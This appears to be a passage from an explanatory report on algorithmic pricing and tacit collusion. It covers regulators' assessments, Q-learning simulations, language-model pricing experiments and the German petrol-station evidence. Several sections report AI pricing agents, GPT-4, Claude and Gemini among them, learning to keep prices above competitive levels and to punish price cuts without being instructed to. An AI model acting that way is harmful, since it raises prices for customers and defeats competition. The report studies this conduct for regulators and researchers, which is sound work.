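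The UK's paper for the OECD focused more on what authorities had already seen. The CMA described its 2016 case against two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, which had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to keep to the agreement. The CMA treated collusion by self-learning algorithms as something regulators still needed to understand. It also considered collusion and price discrimination "likely to be mutually exclusive", because colluding firms settle on a single price, while price discrimination involves charging different customers different prices.

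Among the invited experts, the law professor Michal Gal was more worried. In *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination*, Gal (2017) started from three conditions for coordination that the economist George Stigler set out in 1964. Firms must reach an understanding about price, notice when one of them departs from it, and credibly threaten retaliation. She argued that algorithms help with all three. They can calculate a jointly profitable price for many firms, tell a deliberate price cut from a reaction to changing costs, and retaliate before customers notice the cut. Rivals that can read or work out a firm's algorithm can also predict its responses, although this is much harder if the firm uses a neural network.

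Gal also said that researchers should compare a market that has algorithms with the same market without them, not with the high street of earlier decades. Online trade might make demand harder to predict, for example, but it would do so whether or not sellers used algorithms. She expected no coordination where newcomers could enter easily, or where demand fluctuated so much that firms could not tell whether their sales had fallen because of weak demand or a rival's price cut. She conceded that economic models were of limited help in explaining how firms arrive at a high price. Gal argued that algorithms remove obstacles to collusion, but she did not measure how often firms then collude.

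### The sceptics

Some scholars thought the warnings went far beyond the evidence. In *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the competition lawyer Nicolas Petit compared the new literature to science fiction and called for research into how firms actually used pricing algorithms. Thibault Schrepel argued in *Here's Why Algorithms Are NOT (Really) a Thing* (2017) that algorithms mostly gave firms new ways to do things that competition law already covered.

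The authorities largely accepted the point about evidence. The OECD called for more research and advised against hasty regulation. It agreed with Schrepel on the law for cartels that use software, but did not think existing rules covered firms whose algorithms aligned prices without any contact.

Economists had already objected to the idea that markets with few sellers drift into tacit collusion. The OECD listed several of their objections, including slow reactions to price cuts, limited capacity, differences between firms, and competition from smaller sellers and newcomers. Faster software resolves only the objection about slow reactions. The OECD partly acknowledged this when it wrote that differences between products and costs would still make collusion difficult.

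Ulrich Schwalbe, a German economist, doubted that learning algorithms would coordinate as easily as lawyers supposed. In 2018 the CMA drew on his work to report that complex deep-learning algorithms often failed to cooperate in simulations, while some very simple ones succeeded. If he was right, progress in artificial intelligence would not necessarily lead to more collusion.

### The CMA in 2018

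For its October 2018 working paper, the CMA reviewed the academic literature, contacted a small number of software suppliers, spoke to other competition authorities and ran its own tests for personalised pricing. Its direct evidence about how pricing software worked came from two suppliers. One sold ready-made algorithms to sellers on Amazon, and the other managed its clients' Amazon prices.

The suppliers told the CMA that they helped clients respond quickly to competition and increase sales. They also said that raising prices at quiet times of day might reduce competitive pressure. This resembles the night-time signals that the OECD had imagined a year earlier. The CMA suggested that a program could test rivals' reactions while few customers were buying, learn that undercutting leads to a price war, and then avoid undercutting at busier times. However, the CMA did not measure whether the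 tactic had raised prices.

#### Why hub and spoke came first

The CMA considered hub and spoke the most immediate risk among Ezrachi and Stucke's scenarios for tacit collusion, because it only requires firms to adopt the same pricing software. The predictable agent and the autonomous machine depend on advanced algorithms coming into wide use. The CMA did not have a series of cases to support this ranking.

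The CMA did not think that identical software would be enough for tacit collusion. A firm would first have to know that its rivals used the same program, and if firms told each other which program they used, they would come close to explicit collusion. Even then, each firm could switch to another program and undercut the rest.

It was more concerned about rivals that hand their pricing decisions to the same supplier. The risk depends on how much of the market the supplier serves, whether it uses confidential data from several clients and whether it profits when all of them charge more. If a supplier earned 1% of both shops' sales in the earlier example, it would collect 12 a day at a price of 12 but only 8 a day at the competitive price of 8. It would therefore gain from the higher price, and neither shop would have to propose anything to the other.

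#### Who would choose a cooperative algorithm?

In many of the simulations that the CMA reviewed, researchers gave each firm an algorithm and observed whether prices rose, but did not examine whether a real firm would choose or keep that algorithm. This is a weakness because a firm whose algorithm maintains a high price can easily lose sales to a rival whose algorithm undercuts it.

The results were also fragile. In one study of the prisoner's dilemma, average payoffs were lower when there was a 1% or 5% chance that a move would be misreported. In another study, firms used the simple learning rule described earlier to set output instead of price. They ended up cooperating, but small random changes in costs or demand restored competition. David Foster, an economist at a consultancy, simulated several firms selling different products. Prices became collusive when all the firms used the same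 trial-and-error algorithm, but not when only one large firm did.

In a 2016 theoretical model by Bruno Salcedo, firms commit to a pricing algorithm for a while and occasionally get a chance to decode their rivals' algorithms and revise their own. A firm can therefore program an offer into its algorithm, such as a rule to match any price increase, and wait for a rival to decode it. If customers arrive often and revisions are rare, the industry's long-run profits come close to those of a monopoly.

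The CMA questioned whether real firms could decode each other's algorithms so completely, especially if their rivals used learning algorithms or personalised prices. It also cited Schwalbe's objection that firms that read offers in each other's software are in effect communicating. If so, Salcedo's model would describe something closer to explicit collusion.

These doubts led the CMA to a narrower conclusion than the OECD's. It expected algorithms to matter most in markets already prone to coordination, where they might be the "last piece of the puzzle". It thought sustained collusion was less likely than not in highly competitive markets, or in markets with many sellers, very different products and easy entry.

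#### Personalised pricing as an obstacle

Ezrachi and Stucke had also suggested that firms could combine tacit collusion with personalised pricing by keeping a high public price for most customers and making secret individual offers to the most valuable ones. The CMA, which had argued that personalised pricing undermines tacit collusion, replied that a firm could also use secret offers to undercut its rivals without detection. If most of the industry's profit came from the valuable customers, these offers would bring back competition in the most important part of the market.

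This reply is reassuring only if firms personalise their prices. In October 2017 the CMA tested 30 products on ten websites, including Amazon, Tesco and Booking.com. It compared operating systems, logged-in and anonymous users, and direct visits with visits through comparison or cashback sites. It found differences in search results but hardly any sign of personalised prices apart from advertised discounts for members. Personalised pricing therefore appeared too rare in most retail markets to protect customers from collusion.

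#### Warning signs

The CMA listed several features of pricing software that might help an authority decide where to look:

- The software makes prices simple and predictable, for instance by always matching a rival.
- Many competitors use the same software or give their software the same objective.
- The software uses data from several competitors.
- The software gives weight to future profit.

None of these is proof. Competitive shops match prices too, and the CMA recognised that a rule to raise prices when a rival does can be a normal way to maximise profit. It also warned against relying on the test of future profit, because even very simple algorithms that consider only current revenue can reach collusive prices in stable conditions.

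A week before the paper came out, the CMA's chief economic adviser said in a Berlin talk, *Digital pricing and algorithms* (Walker, 2018), that it was not yet clear whether algorithmic pricing would lead to tacit collusion. He stressed that firms compete through their choice of algorithm as well as through the prices it sets. His possible responses included auditing what a program aims to maximise, objecting to "black box" algorithms and slowing down reactions. He was not sure which was right, but was certain that ignoring the issue would be a mistake.

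### Germany and France, 2018 and 2019

Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the government, discussed algorithms and collusion in its 2018 biennial report. It recommended using sector inquiries to observe markets more closely and allowing consumer associations to request them. It saw stricter liability rules as an option if evidence of harm emerged later.

In November 2019 the French and German competition authorities published a second joint paper, *Algorithms and Competition*, which describes three scenarios. In the first, firms use algorithms to carry out an existing agreement. In the second, a third party such as a software supplier provides competitors with the same algorithm or coordinated ones. In the third, firms use separate algorithms without any contact with each other, and their prices still align. The third scenario combines Ezrachi and Stucke's predictable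 agent and autonomous machine.

The two authorities could draw on real cases in which algorithms supported an agreement. For collusion between separate algorithms, they relied mainly on experiments, and they considered it an open question whether such collusion could arise in real markets. They concluded that existing competition law was sufficient for the situations they had dealt with so far. Those situations did not include collusion between independent learning algorithms, so the conclusion left open whether the law could deal with it.

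### How the CMA's view had changed by 2021

In January 2021 the CMA published *Algorithms*, a paper on the harms that algorithms can cause. The paper calls collusion "an increasingly significant risk" if more complex pricing algorithms become widespread. In 2018 the CMA had emphasised that complex algorithms often failed to cooperate.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues had since shown in simulations that fairly simple learning algorithms could learn on their own to keep prices high and punish price cuts, though only after many rounds in a stable market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues had estimated that German petrol stations with local competitors increased their margins by about 9% after adopting algorithmic pricing. The CMA believed the German study was the first empirical study of how algorithmic pricing affected competition in a real market, and still described the evidence as scarce.

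Its figures on adoption were less reliable. It reported that about 28% of the retailers in the European Commission's inquiry used software to track rivals and then adjusted their own prices. That figure includes retailers that changed their prices by hand. Only about 11% automated any of their price changes.

The CMA also became less confident about the law. In 2018 it suggested that existing rules on hub-and-spoke arrangements might be enough if an authority could establish certain facts. In 2021 it wrote that it was not yet clear whether authorities could object to hub-and-spoke arrangements or autonomous tacit collusion when competitors had no direct contact and no common intention to restrict competition. It still held firms responsible for the effects of their algorithms, including unintended ones.

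## Simulations of algorithms that learn to keep prices high

In computer simulations, simple learning algorithms have come to charge well above the competitive price without being told to and with no contact except through their prices. The best-known simulation is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Its two sellers captured about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned, but took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to do so. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since reached similar results within 300 rounds. The results depend on the algorithm, the timing of price changes and whether people can overrule the software.

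### How Q-learning works

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method from 1989. The algorithm starts with no information about how customers or rivals behave. It keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each price it might charge. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total present and future profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards.

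Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm finds the row for its current situation.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest Q-value in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random to see what happens.
3. It observes its profit and the new situation.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used.

The update formula is:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

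Here, s is the situation, p is the price charged, and π is the profit in that round. The last term, max Q(s′, p′), is the highest value in the row for the new situation, s′. The learning rate, α, is the weight on new information, and δ is the discount factor, as before.

For example, suppose that both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round and earned 0.32 each. One algorithm now tries 1.62, a choice its table values at 6.20. The lower price attracts customers and raises its profit to 0.35. The best entry in its row for the new situation is 6.00. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new value is:

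0.85 × 6.20 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.18

The profits come from the simulated market, but the two table values are made up for illustration. Undercutting raised profit in this round, but the Q-value of undercutting fell because, in the algorithm's experience, a price cut leads to a less profitable situation. Earning 0.32 every round forever is worth 0.32 / (1 − 0.95), or 6.4, so an algorithm with accurate estimates would go back to 1.78.

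### The simulated market

Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, each of which costs 1 to supply. They set prices at the same time, and customers buy from one of them or from neither. Each seller chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices that run from just below the competitive price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.93.

The algorithms remember only the two prices from the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, each with 15 prices to choose from, for a table of 3,375 cells. Learning is slow because each round updates only one cell. The algorithms begin by choosing prices entirely at random and experiment less over time.

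Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate and ran 1,000 sessions for each. They treated a session as finished once neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Sessions took about 850,000 rounds on average with mid-range settings, and several million when the algorithms experimented a lot.

### High prices and punishment

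To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used a profit-gain index:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1, or 100%, when they are at the monopoly level. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.322 per round. Each would earn 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, so the index is about 87%. But 1.78 is only two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so the index can make the effect on customers look larger than it is.

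Across all combinations of settings, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the experiment the researchers examined most closely, it was 85%.

To test why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers waited until the algorithms had finished learning, then overrode one of them for a single round and set its price at the level that would earn the most in that round. The other algorithm cut its own price in response, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the original cut. The original cut was unprofitable over time in more than 95% of cases, and on average it reduced the overridden algorithm's discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

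This punishment is much milder than the endless price war in the textbook model, and prices stayed above the competitive level throughout. It also lets the algorithms recover when one of them cuts its price while experimenting.

### Too many rounds for real shops

A shop that changed its prices every 15 minutes would need about 24 years to complete 850,000 rounds, and one that changed them daily would need more than 2,300 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged this problem and partly answered it by noting that profits begin to rise well before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its algorithm on a computer before using it in a real market.

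They tested the second answer by pairing trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, which suggests that the algorithms had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. At one price change every 15 minutes, a tenth of the original 850,000 rounds would still take more than two years. The new partners had also trained in exactly the same market, whereas a real market would differ from any simulation of it. In 2022, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that Q-learning algorithms did not price collusively outside the market in which they had trained, according to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026).

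The objection is therefore strong against Q-learning in ordinary shops. It would be weaker against a faster algorithm, but some faster algorithms do not keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested learning methods that use the rival's price to calculate what the algorithm would have earned at every other price. Pairs of these algorithms settled at competitive prices within 10,000 rounds.

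### Collusion or a failure to learn

High prices can also come from algorithms that have learned badly. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that simulated firms using Q-learning kept output low, and so prices high, even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profit. Such firms cannot punish a rival or be deterred by punishment. Economists call this spurious collusion, as distinct from genuine collusion, in which firms keep prices high because undercutting would be unprofitable.

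Conjeaud and colleagues explain how spurious collusion can arise between two algorithms without memory that choose between a high price and a low one. When both charge the low price, profits are poor and the Q-value of the low price falls, while that of the high price doesn't change because the algorithms update only the Q-value of the price they have used. Eventually both switch to the high price at about the same time, earn more and stay there until one of them tries the low price again.

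Calvano and colleagues argued that their own result was genuine. When they made the algorithms short-sighted by reducing δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and removing the algorithms' memory also brought profits close to the competitive level. After a small forced price cut, both algorithms cut their prices further before recovering. A system that was merely drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to make those further cuts.

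Some researchers questioned whether the algorithms were really colluding. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive prices could arise because the algorithms experiment too little. Epivent and Lambin observed in 2024 that the algorithms punish price rises as well as price cuts, which is hard to explain if punishment is meant to keep prices high. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that prices depend on whether an algorithm also learns from the profits that other prices would have brought. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the algorithms in that study explored mechanically, whereas algorithms that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

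Customers pay the same high price whether the algorithms have learned to collude or have failed to learn to compete, but the difference affects how long that price would last. A firm with a better algorithm could profit by undercutting a rival that had simply failed to learn. In the 2020 experiment, undercutting would have gained little once learning had finished. Both algorithms were making the best possible response to each other in about half the sessions, and on average their profits were only 0.2% below the best available. The forced price cuts are good evidence that undercutting was unprofitable, although the algorithms' reaction to price rises remains puzzling.

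### More sellers, different products and other algorithms

Calvano and colleagues also changed the market in several ways, one at a time.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random | 80% with smaller swings, 70% with larger ones |
| The two products are perfect substitutes | More than 77% |
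| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | Less than 60% |

The gain falls as the number of sellers rises, as theory predicts, but more slowly than in many experiments with people, who rarely collude tacitly in groups of three and almost never in groups of four. A real online shop may face several of these complications at once, but the researchers did not test them together.

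Changing the algorithm can affect prices more than changing the market. Bichler and colleagues paired each of seven standard learning methods with itself and with every other, in a market with identical products where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include a method called UCB had reached competitive prices. UCB gives extra credit to prices it has tried less often, and two UCB sellers kept their prices near the maximum. The finding that learning algorithms can keep prices high therefore extends to some other methods, but not to learning software in general.

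### When sellers reprice at different times

In most of these simulations both sellers change their prices at the same moment. Real shops rarely do. Conjeaud and colleagues let each seller reprice at random times and varied the probability that the other would reprice at the same moment. They compared three versions of Q-learning:

- Algorithms with no memory stopped colluding when their price changes did not coincide. If one switched to the high price, the other was still charging the low one, so the switch did not pay.
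- Algorithms that knew only the rival's *average* price since their own last change colluded very little when they repriced separately, and hardly ever learned to punish price cuts.
- Algorithms that knew the rival's *current* price continued to collude, and to punish price cuts, even when they never repriced together.

The last version most closely resembles a retailer whose software collects rivals' prices almost continuously, so differences in timing do not protect that retailer's customers. Such differences protect customers more where sellers have only old or averaged information. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that online platforms could disclose prices averaged over time instead of current prices.

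Earlier research had suggested that sellers might profit from ignoring their rivals. A seller that treats its market as a monopoly mistakes the effect of rivals' prices for changes in its own demand, and if every seller does this, prices may settle at a high level. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) analysed this mathematically for sellers that estimate demand from noisy sales data. When every seller ignored its rivals and experimented too little, prices could settle almost anywhere. Three simulations with the same settings ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price and in between. With enough experimentation, prices became competitive. A seller that tracked its rivals earned more than one that did not, so every seller had a reason to start tracking. Once they all did, prices were competitive.

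Access to rivals' prices thus supports collusion in one model and competition in the other, because the software uses those prices differently. The sellers in Wu and Zeevi's model use them to estimate demand and then maximise their revenue for the next round alone. The Q-learning algorithms base each price on what the rival has just charged, and they take future profit into account. An authority would therefore learn little from knowing only that a shop's software collects competitors' prices.

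### When sellers also bid for advertising

Sellers on marketplaces such as Amazon set prices and also pay for prominent positions in the search results. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated two Q-learning sellers that each chose both a price and an advertising bid. When customers found it hard to search beyond the first few products, the algorithms settled on prices below the competitive level.

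Sellers that bid against each other for the top position raise each other's advertising costs and pass some of that cost on to customers. Both would be better off if they bid less, and the algorithms learned to do so. With lower costs, the sellers earned more by charging less and attracting more customers to the platform. The competitive price in this comparison includes the cost of a bidding war, so the result does not apply to sellers that compete on price alone.

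Zhao and Berman then examined Amazon data for more than 2,000 search terms and about 2 million products. Prices were lower where higher search costs coincided with greater use of algorithms, as their model predicts. But they inferred the use of algorithms from patterns in sellers' prices, and the correlation does not show that sellers' software had learned to bid less for advertising. The simulation is most relevant to marketplaces where sellers spend heavily on advertising and a study of prices alone could miss what their software learns about bidding.

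### Language models as price setters

Language models do not have to learn a market from scratch, so the objection about learning time largely disappears. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each round, each model received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer.

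The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. A shop that repriced daily would take ten months to complete 300 rounds. One version told the model to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. The other pointed out that a seller who charges less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's.

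GPT-4's notes sometimes referred to avoiding price wars. To find out whether this affected its prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose on average by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The notes influenced prices but explain only part of why they were high. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing algorithms.

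*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the experiment to four sellers and to models from different companies. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows all the unmixed markets and some of the mixed ones.

| Models setting the four prices | Average profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
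| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that the sellers lost customers and profit. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices, although the market with one of each model came close to the competitive price.

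The results depended heavily on the models' opening prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both largely stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds. From then on, Gemini responded to a new undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. When two DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less than two Gemini sellers, they earned more and met little retaliation. High prices that persist with so little punishment look more like inertia than collusion, and a more alert competitor could exploit them. Lee used each company's cheapest model with minimal reasoning, so stronger models might behave differently.

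How a seller uses the model also affects prices. In a simulated market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high against copies of themselves when they chose a new price every round from the full price history. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models instead received a summary and updated their strategy only every 25 rounds. The second arrangement is much cheaper to run, which could make it attractive to a shop with thousands of low-priced products.

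### When people decide whether to use the algorithm

In 2018 the CMA asked whether a real firm would choose a cooperative algorithm and keep it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, studied this question in a laboratory experiment with 300 people. Pairs of participants sold an identical product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper seller and would pay at most 4. One group set all prices themselves. Another could hand over pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and a third could take the algorithm's advice but overrule it in any round.

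The researchers had trained the algorithm with Q-learning. It charged 4 as long as both sellers did, and dropped to 1 if the other seller undercut it. Two sellers charging 4 earned 120 each per round. A seller that undercut at 3 earned 180, but then only 30 in the next round if both charged 1. Undercutting therefore reduced its total over the two rounds from 240 to 210.

Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the group and the game. Adoption was higher when they could overrule it, and declined with experience. In the first of five games, prices were highest in the group that could hand over control completely. By the last game, both groups with access to the algorithm had lower prices than the group without it. Participants had repeatedly overruled the algorithm or undercut sellers who relied on it, which made it less attractive.

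Many of these participants did not stick with the algorithm, even though they knew it could raise profits. This matters for retail because staff at some companies in the Norwegian survey approved each price the software proposed. Simulations in which two algorithms run without interruption probably overstate the risk of tacit collusion at such companies. They are more informative about sellers that let their repricers run unattended.

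## Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence that pricing software can raise prices in a real retail market comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that stations increased their margins after adopting the software, but only if they had local rivals. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. However, the researchers could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred this from changes in how each station set its prices.

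### Why fuel suits pricing software

The fuel market meets several of the conditions that make tacit collusion easier. Standard petrol is much the same everywhere, so drivers choose mainly by price and location, and each station competes with only a few others nearby. The national market is also concentrated, with six companies accounting for 84% of German fuel sales, according to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026).

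Prices are also unusually visible. Since August 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, a public body that passes the data on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. The authorities were worried about tacit collusion and high prices, and wanted to help drivers find the cheapest station nearby.

Rivals can read the same data, so the German state now collects prices for them. The OECD had thought that collecting the data might be the hardest part of monitoring competitors. Learning algorithms can also train on the database's years of past prices. France and Spain have similar disclosure rules.

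German stations changed their prices once or twice a day when the database started and up to about 20 times a day by 2024, according to *Competition in the road fuel sector* (Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis, 2024), a report for the Swedish competition authority. Many of these changes follow an Edgeworth cycle, in which prices jump and then fall gradually until the next jump. Jung and colleagues report that German stations went from one cycle a day to seven or eight. A manager would struggle to keep up with that by hand, so stations have an obvious reason to buy pricing software.

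Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis examined fuel price comparison tools in Germany, Austria, Italy and Portugal and found no clear evidence that the tools had lowered prices overall.

### What the software does

The Danish data analytics company a2i Systems supplies pricing software to this market. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, describes the software as widely adopted in Germany.

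Suppliers disclose little about their algorithms, so Clark and Ershov (2023), who also co-wrote the German study, drew a general description from suppliers' promotional material. The programs take in the station's own prices, rivals' prices, sales volumes, costs and market conditions. They first train on past data, then set prices using live data and adjust in response to the resulting sales. Many use reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning.

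The suppliers also said a large majority of their customers let the software run without human intervention. If so, the software at these stations resembles the algorithms in simulations in this respect.

Trade publications suggest that such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. The number of stations that bought it, and the suppliers they used, are harder to establish. Clark and Ershov could not observe which supplier any station used, and they recommended that competition authorities take a census of fuel-pricing software. Uptake varied across Europe. Sweden's competition authority, Konkurrensverket (2024), described fuel pricing by artificial intelligence as still experimental there, though more common in other countries.

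### How the researchers identified adopters

Without a list of users, Assad and colleagues looked for stations whose pricing behaviour had suddenly changed. They had price data for every station in Germany from January 2016 to December 2018. In a version of the study from January 2021, they used three measures for each station:

- the number of price changes in a day
- the average size of a price change
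- the time the station took to respond when a rival changed its price

For each measure, the researchers used the Quandt likelihood ratio test to find the week when a station's behaviour most likely changed. The test splits the station's history at a given week and calculates an F-statistic, which is large if behaviour before and after that week differs by more than ordinary fluctuations would explain. They repeated this for every week in a long window and chose the week with the highest F-statistic.

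Because a station might change one habit for many reasons, the researchers counted it as an adopter only if it had breaks in at least two of the three measures within four weeks of each other. For example, a hypothetical station would count as an adopter if it went from five price changes a day to nine in early June 2017 and cut its response time from an hour to 20 minutes two weeks later. It would not count if it made only the first change.

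About 30% of stations passed this test, and most of the breaks occurred in mid-2017. The timing is the best support for the method. Unrelated changes will sometimes coincide, but there is no reason to expect them to cluster just as the software comes onto the market.

The final version of the study replaced the size of price changes with two other measures: how strongly a station's prices reacted to crude oil price shocks, and how strongly they reacted to local weather. A station still needed two breaks within four weeks to count as an adopter. The share of adopters fell to about 20%.

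These tests cannot show what kind of software a station used. A rule-based algorithm that checks rivals' prices every few minutes would also change prices more often and respond faster than a manager. Friberg's Swedish data include which algorithm each station used and when. Stations that adopted artificial intelligence began changing prices far more often, which supports one of the German measures. But rule-based software was much more common in Sweden, and Friberg's results suggest that algorithms in general responded to price cuts faster than people did. Some of the German adopters may therefore have automated their prices with simple rules.

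### Why headquarters mattered

Simply comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't would be misleading, because stations choose whether to adopt it. A skilled manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways, which would make the software look more effective than it is. If a station bought it because a new competitor was squeezing its margin, the software would look less effective than it is.

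Economists try to solve this problem with an instrumental variable, which makes adoption more likely but has no other connection with the outcome. Assad and colleagues based theirs on the decisions of each brand's headquarters. Fuel brands had helped their stations adopt earlier technologies, such as electronic payment, and a decision for a whole brand should not depend on one manager's skill or on conditions in one town. The researchers could not observe these decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that they had identified as adopters.

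The instrument would fail if headquarters changed something else at the same time. If a brand told all its stations in mid-2017 to stop undercutting, margins would rise and the increase would be mistaken for an effect of the software. Brand-wide pricing changes do happen. Shell, for example, introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015.

The researchers also tried an instrument unrelated to brands, the availability and quality of broadband around each station. Most of the software runs in the cloud and is of little use without a fast connection. The results were similar, though somewhat larger. A change of brand strategy is therefore a less likely explanation, since there is no obvious reason it would have more effect where broadband is better.

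### What happened to margins

In the 2021 version, the average margin of adopters with no competitor in their postcode area did not change significantly, and their highest prices fell slightly. Adopters with local competitors increased their margins by an average of 0.9 cents a litre.

Markets with exactly two stations allow a more direct test. Where only one station adopted algorithmic pricing, margins were the same as where neither did. Where both adopted it, margins were 3.2 cents a litre higher, or about 38%, which adds €1.60 to the station's margin on a 50-litre purchase.

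The results had the same direction in each version of the study, but their size changed. Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper reported a smaller effect in two-station markets, while Clark and Ershov's summary of the final version reported a larger average effect.

| Version | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where every station in the market adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9%, and only outside monopoly markets | 28%, in markets with two stations |
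| January 2021 version | About 9% | About 38%, in markets with two stations |
| 2023 summary of the final version | About 15% | Almost 40%, in markets with two or three stations |

In a 2024 webinar, Ershov gave a lower figure of 30% for markets with two or three stations. The estimates probably differ partly because the researchers changed their measures, which changed the stations they counted as adopters. A rise of roughly 30% to 40% is a safer summary than any single estimate.

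That rise of 30% to 40% applies to a small group of places, so it is not an estimate of the software's effect on the average German driver's fuel bill. If 20% of stations adopted the software and they were scattered at random, both stations would have it in only 4% of two-station markets. The true share depends on which brands adopted it and where their stations are.

#### The year-long delay

In the 2021 version, margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers took this as a sign that the algorithms had to learn how to avoid competing. The stations' behaviour changed at about the same time. When one station cut its price, the other became more likely to cut its own immediately, but responses to price rises did not change comparably. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

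The theory of tacit collusion predicts this when rivals react quickly. Software that experiments with price cuts could learn from its own sales that they are unprofitable. Clark and Ershov call the response "somewhat analogous" to a punishment or price-matching strategy. A person could also have written a price-matching rule, but a fixed rule would normally take effect immediately, so it would not easily explain a year's delay.

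Because of the delay, the database also provides less evidence than its size suggests. Most stations that adopted did so in mid-2017, and the data in that version ended in December 2018, so a typical pair of adopters had only about six months of higher margins on record.

A year is also very short compared with the early simulations. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would make 7,300 changes in a year, less than 1% of the 850,000 rounds that Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed on average. If the German software did learn to collude in a year, it either learned much faster than those algorithms or had already learned from past data.

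### Other explanations

The software might have raised margins by forecasting demand better. Assad and colleagues replied that better forecasts should also help a station with no rivals, yet such stations did not increase their margins after adopting it. This does not fully rule out better forecasting, because knowing how readily drivers switch between stations helps only a station that has rivals. But where there are two stations, that knowledge should help one even if the other has not adopted the software, and margins did not rise when only one of the two had adopted it.

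Postcode areas are a crude way to define a market, since a station that is alone in its postcode may have a rival across the road in the next one. Counting such stations as monopolies would make monopolies look more like other stations, and so would tend to hide the difference that the researchers found.

#### Mistaken adopters

Errors in identifying adopters are a bigger problem. In a simple comparison, random errors make an effect look smaller because they mix adopters with non-adopters. With an instrumental variable, they can make it look larger because they weaken the measured link between the headquarters' decision and the station's. If the researchers had mislabelled one in ten adopters and one in ten non-adopters at random, a true effect of 12% would appear as 15%.

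Non-random errors could be worse. For example, two managers tired of a price war might each start matching the other's cuts immediately. Their response times would fall, other aspects of their pricing might change as well, and the test could count both stations as adopters. Their margins would then rise for reasons unrelated to software. This is unlikely to explain most adopters, because the breaks cluster in mid-2017, but it may explain some.

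An early assessment was cautious. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) rated the 2020 working paper as "weak positive" evidence.

#### A shared supplier

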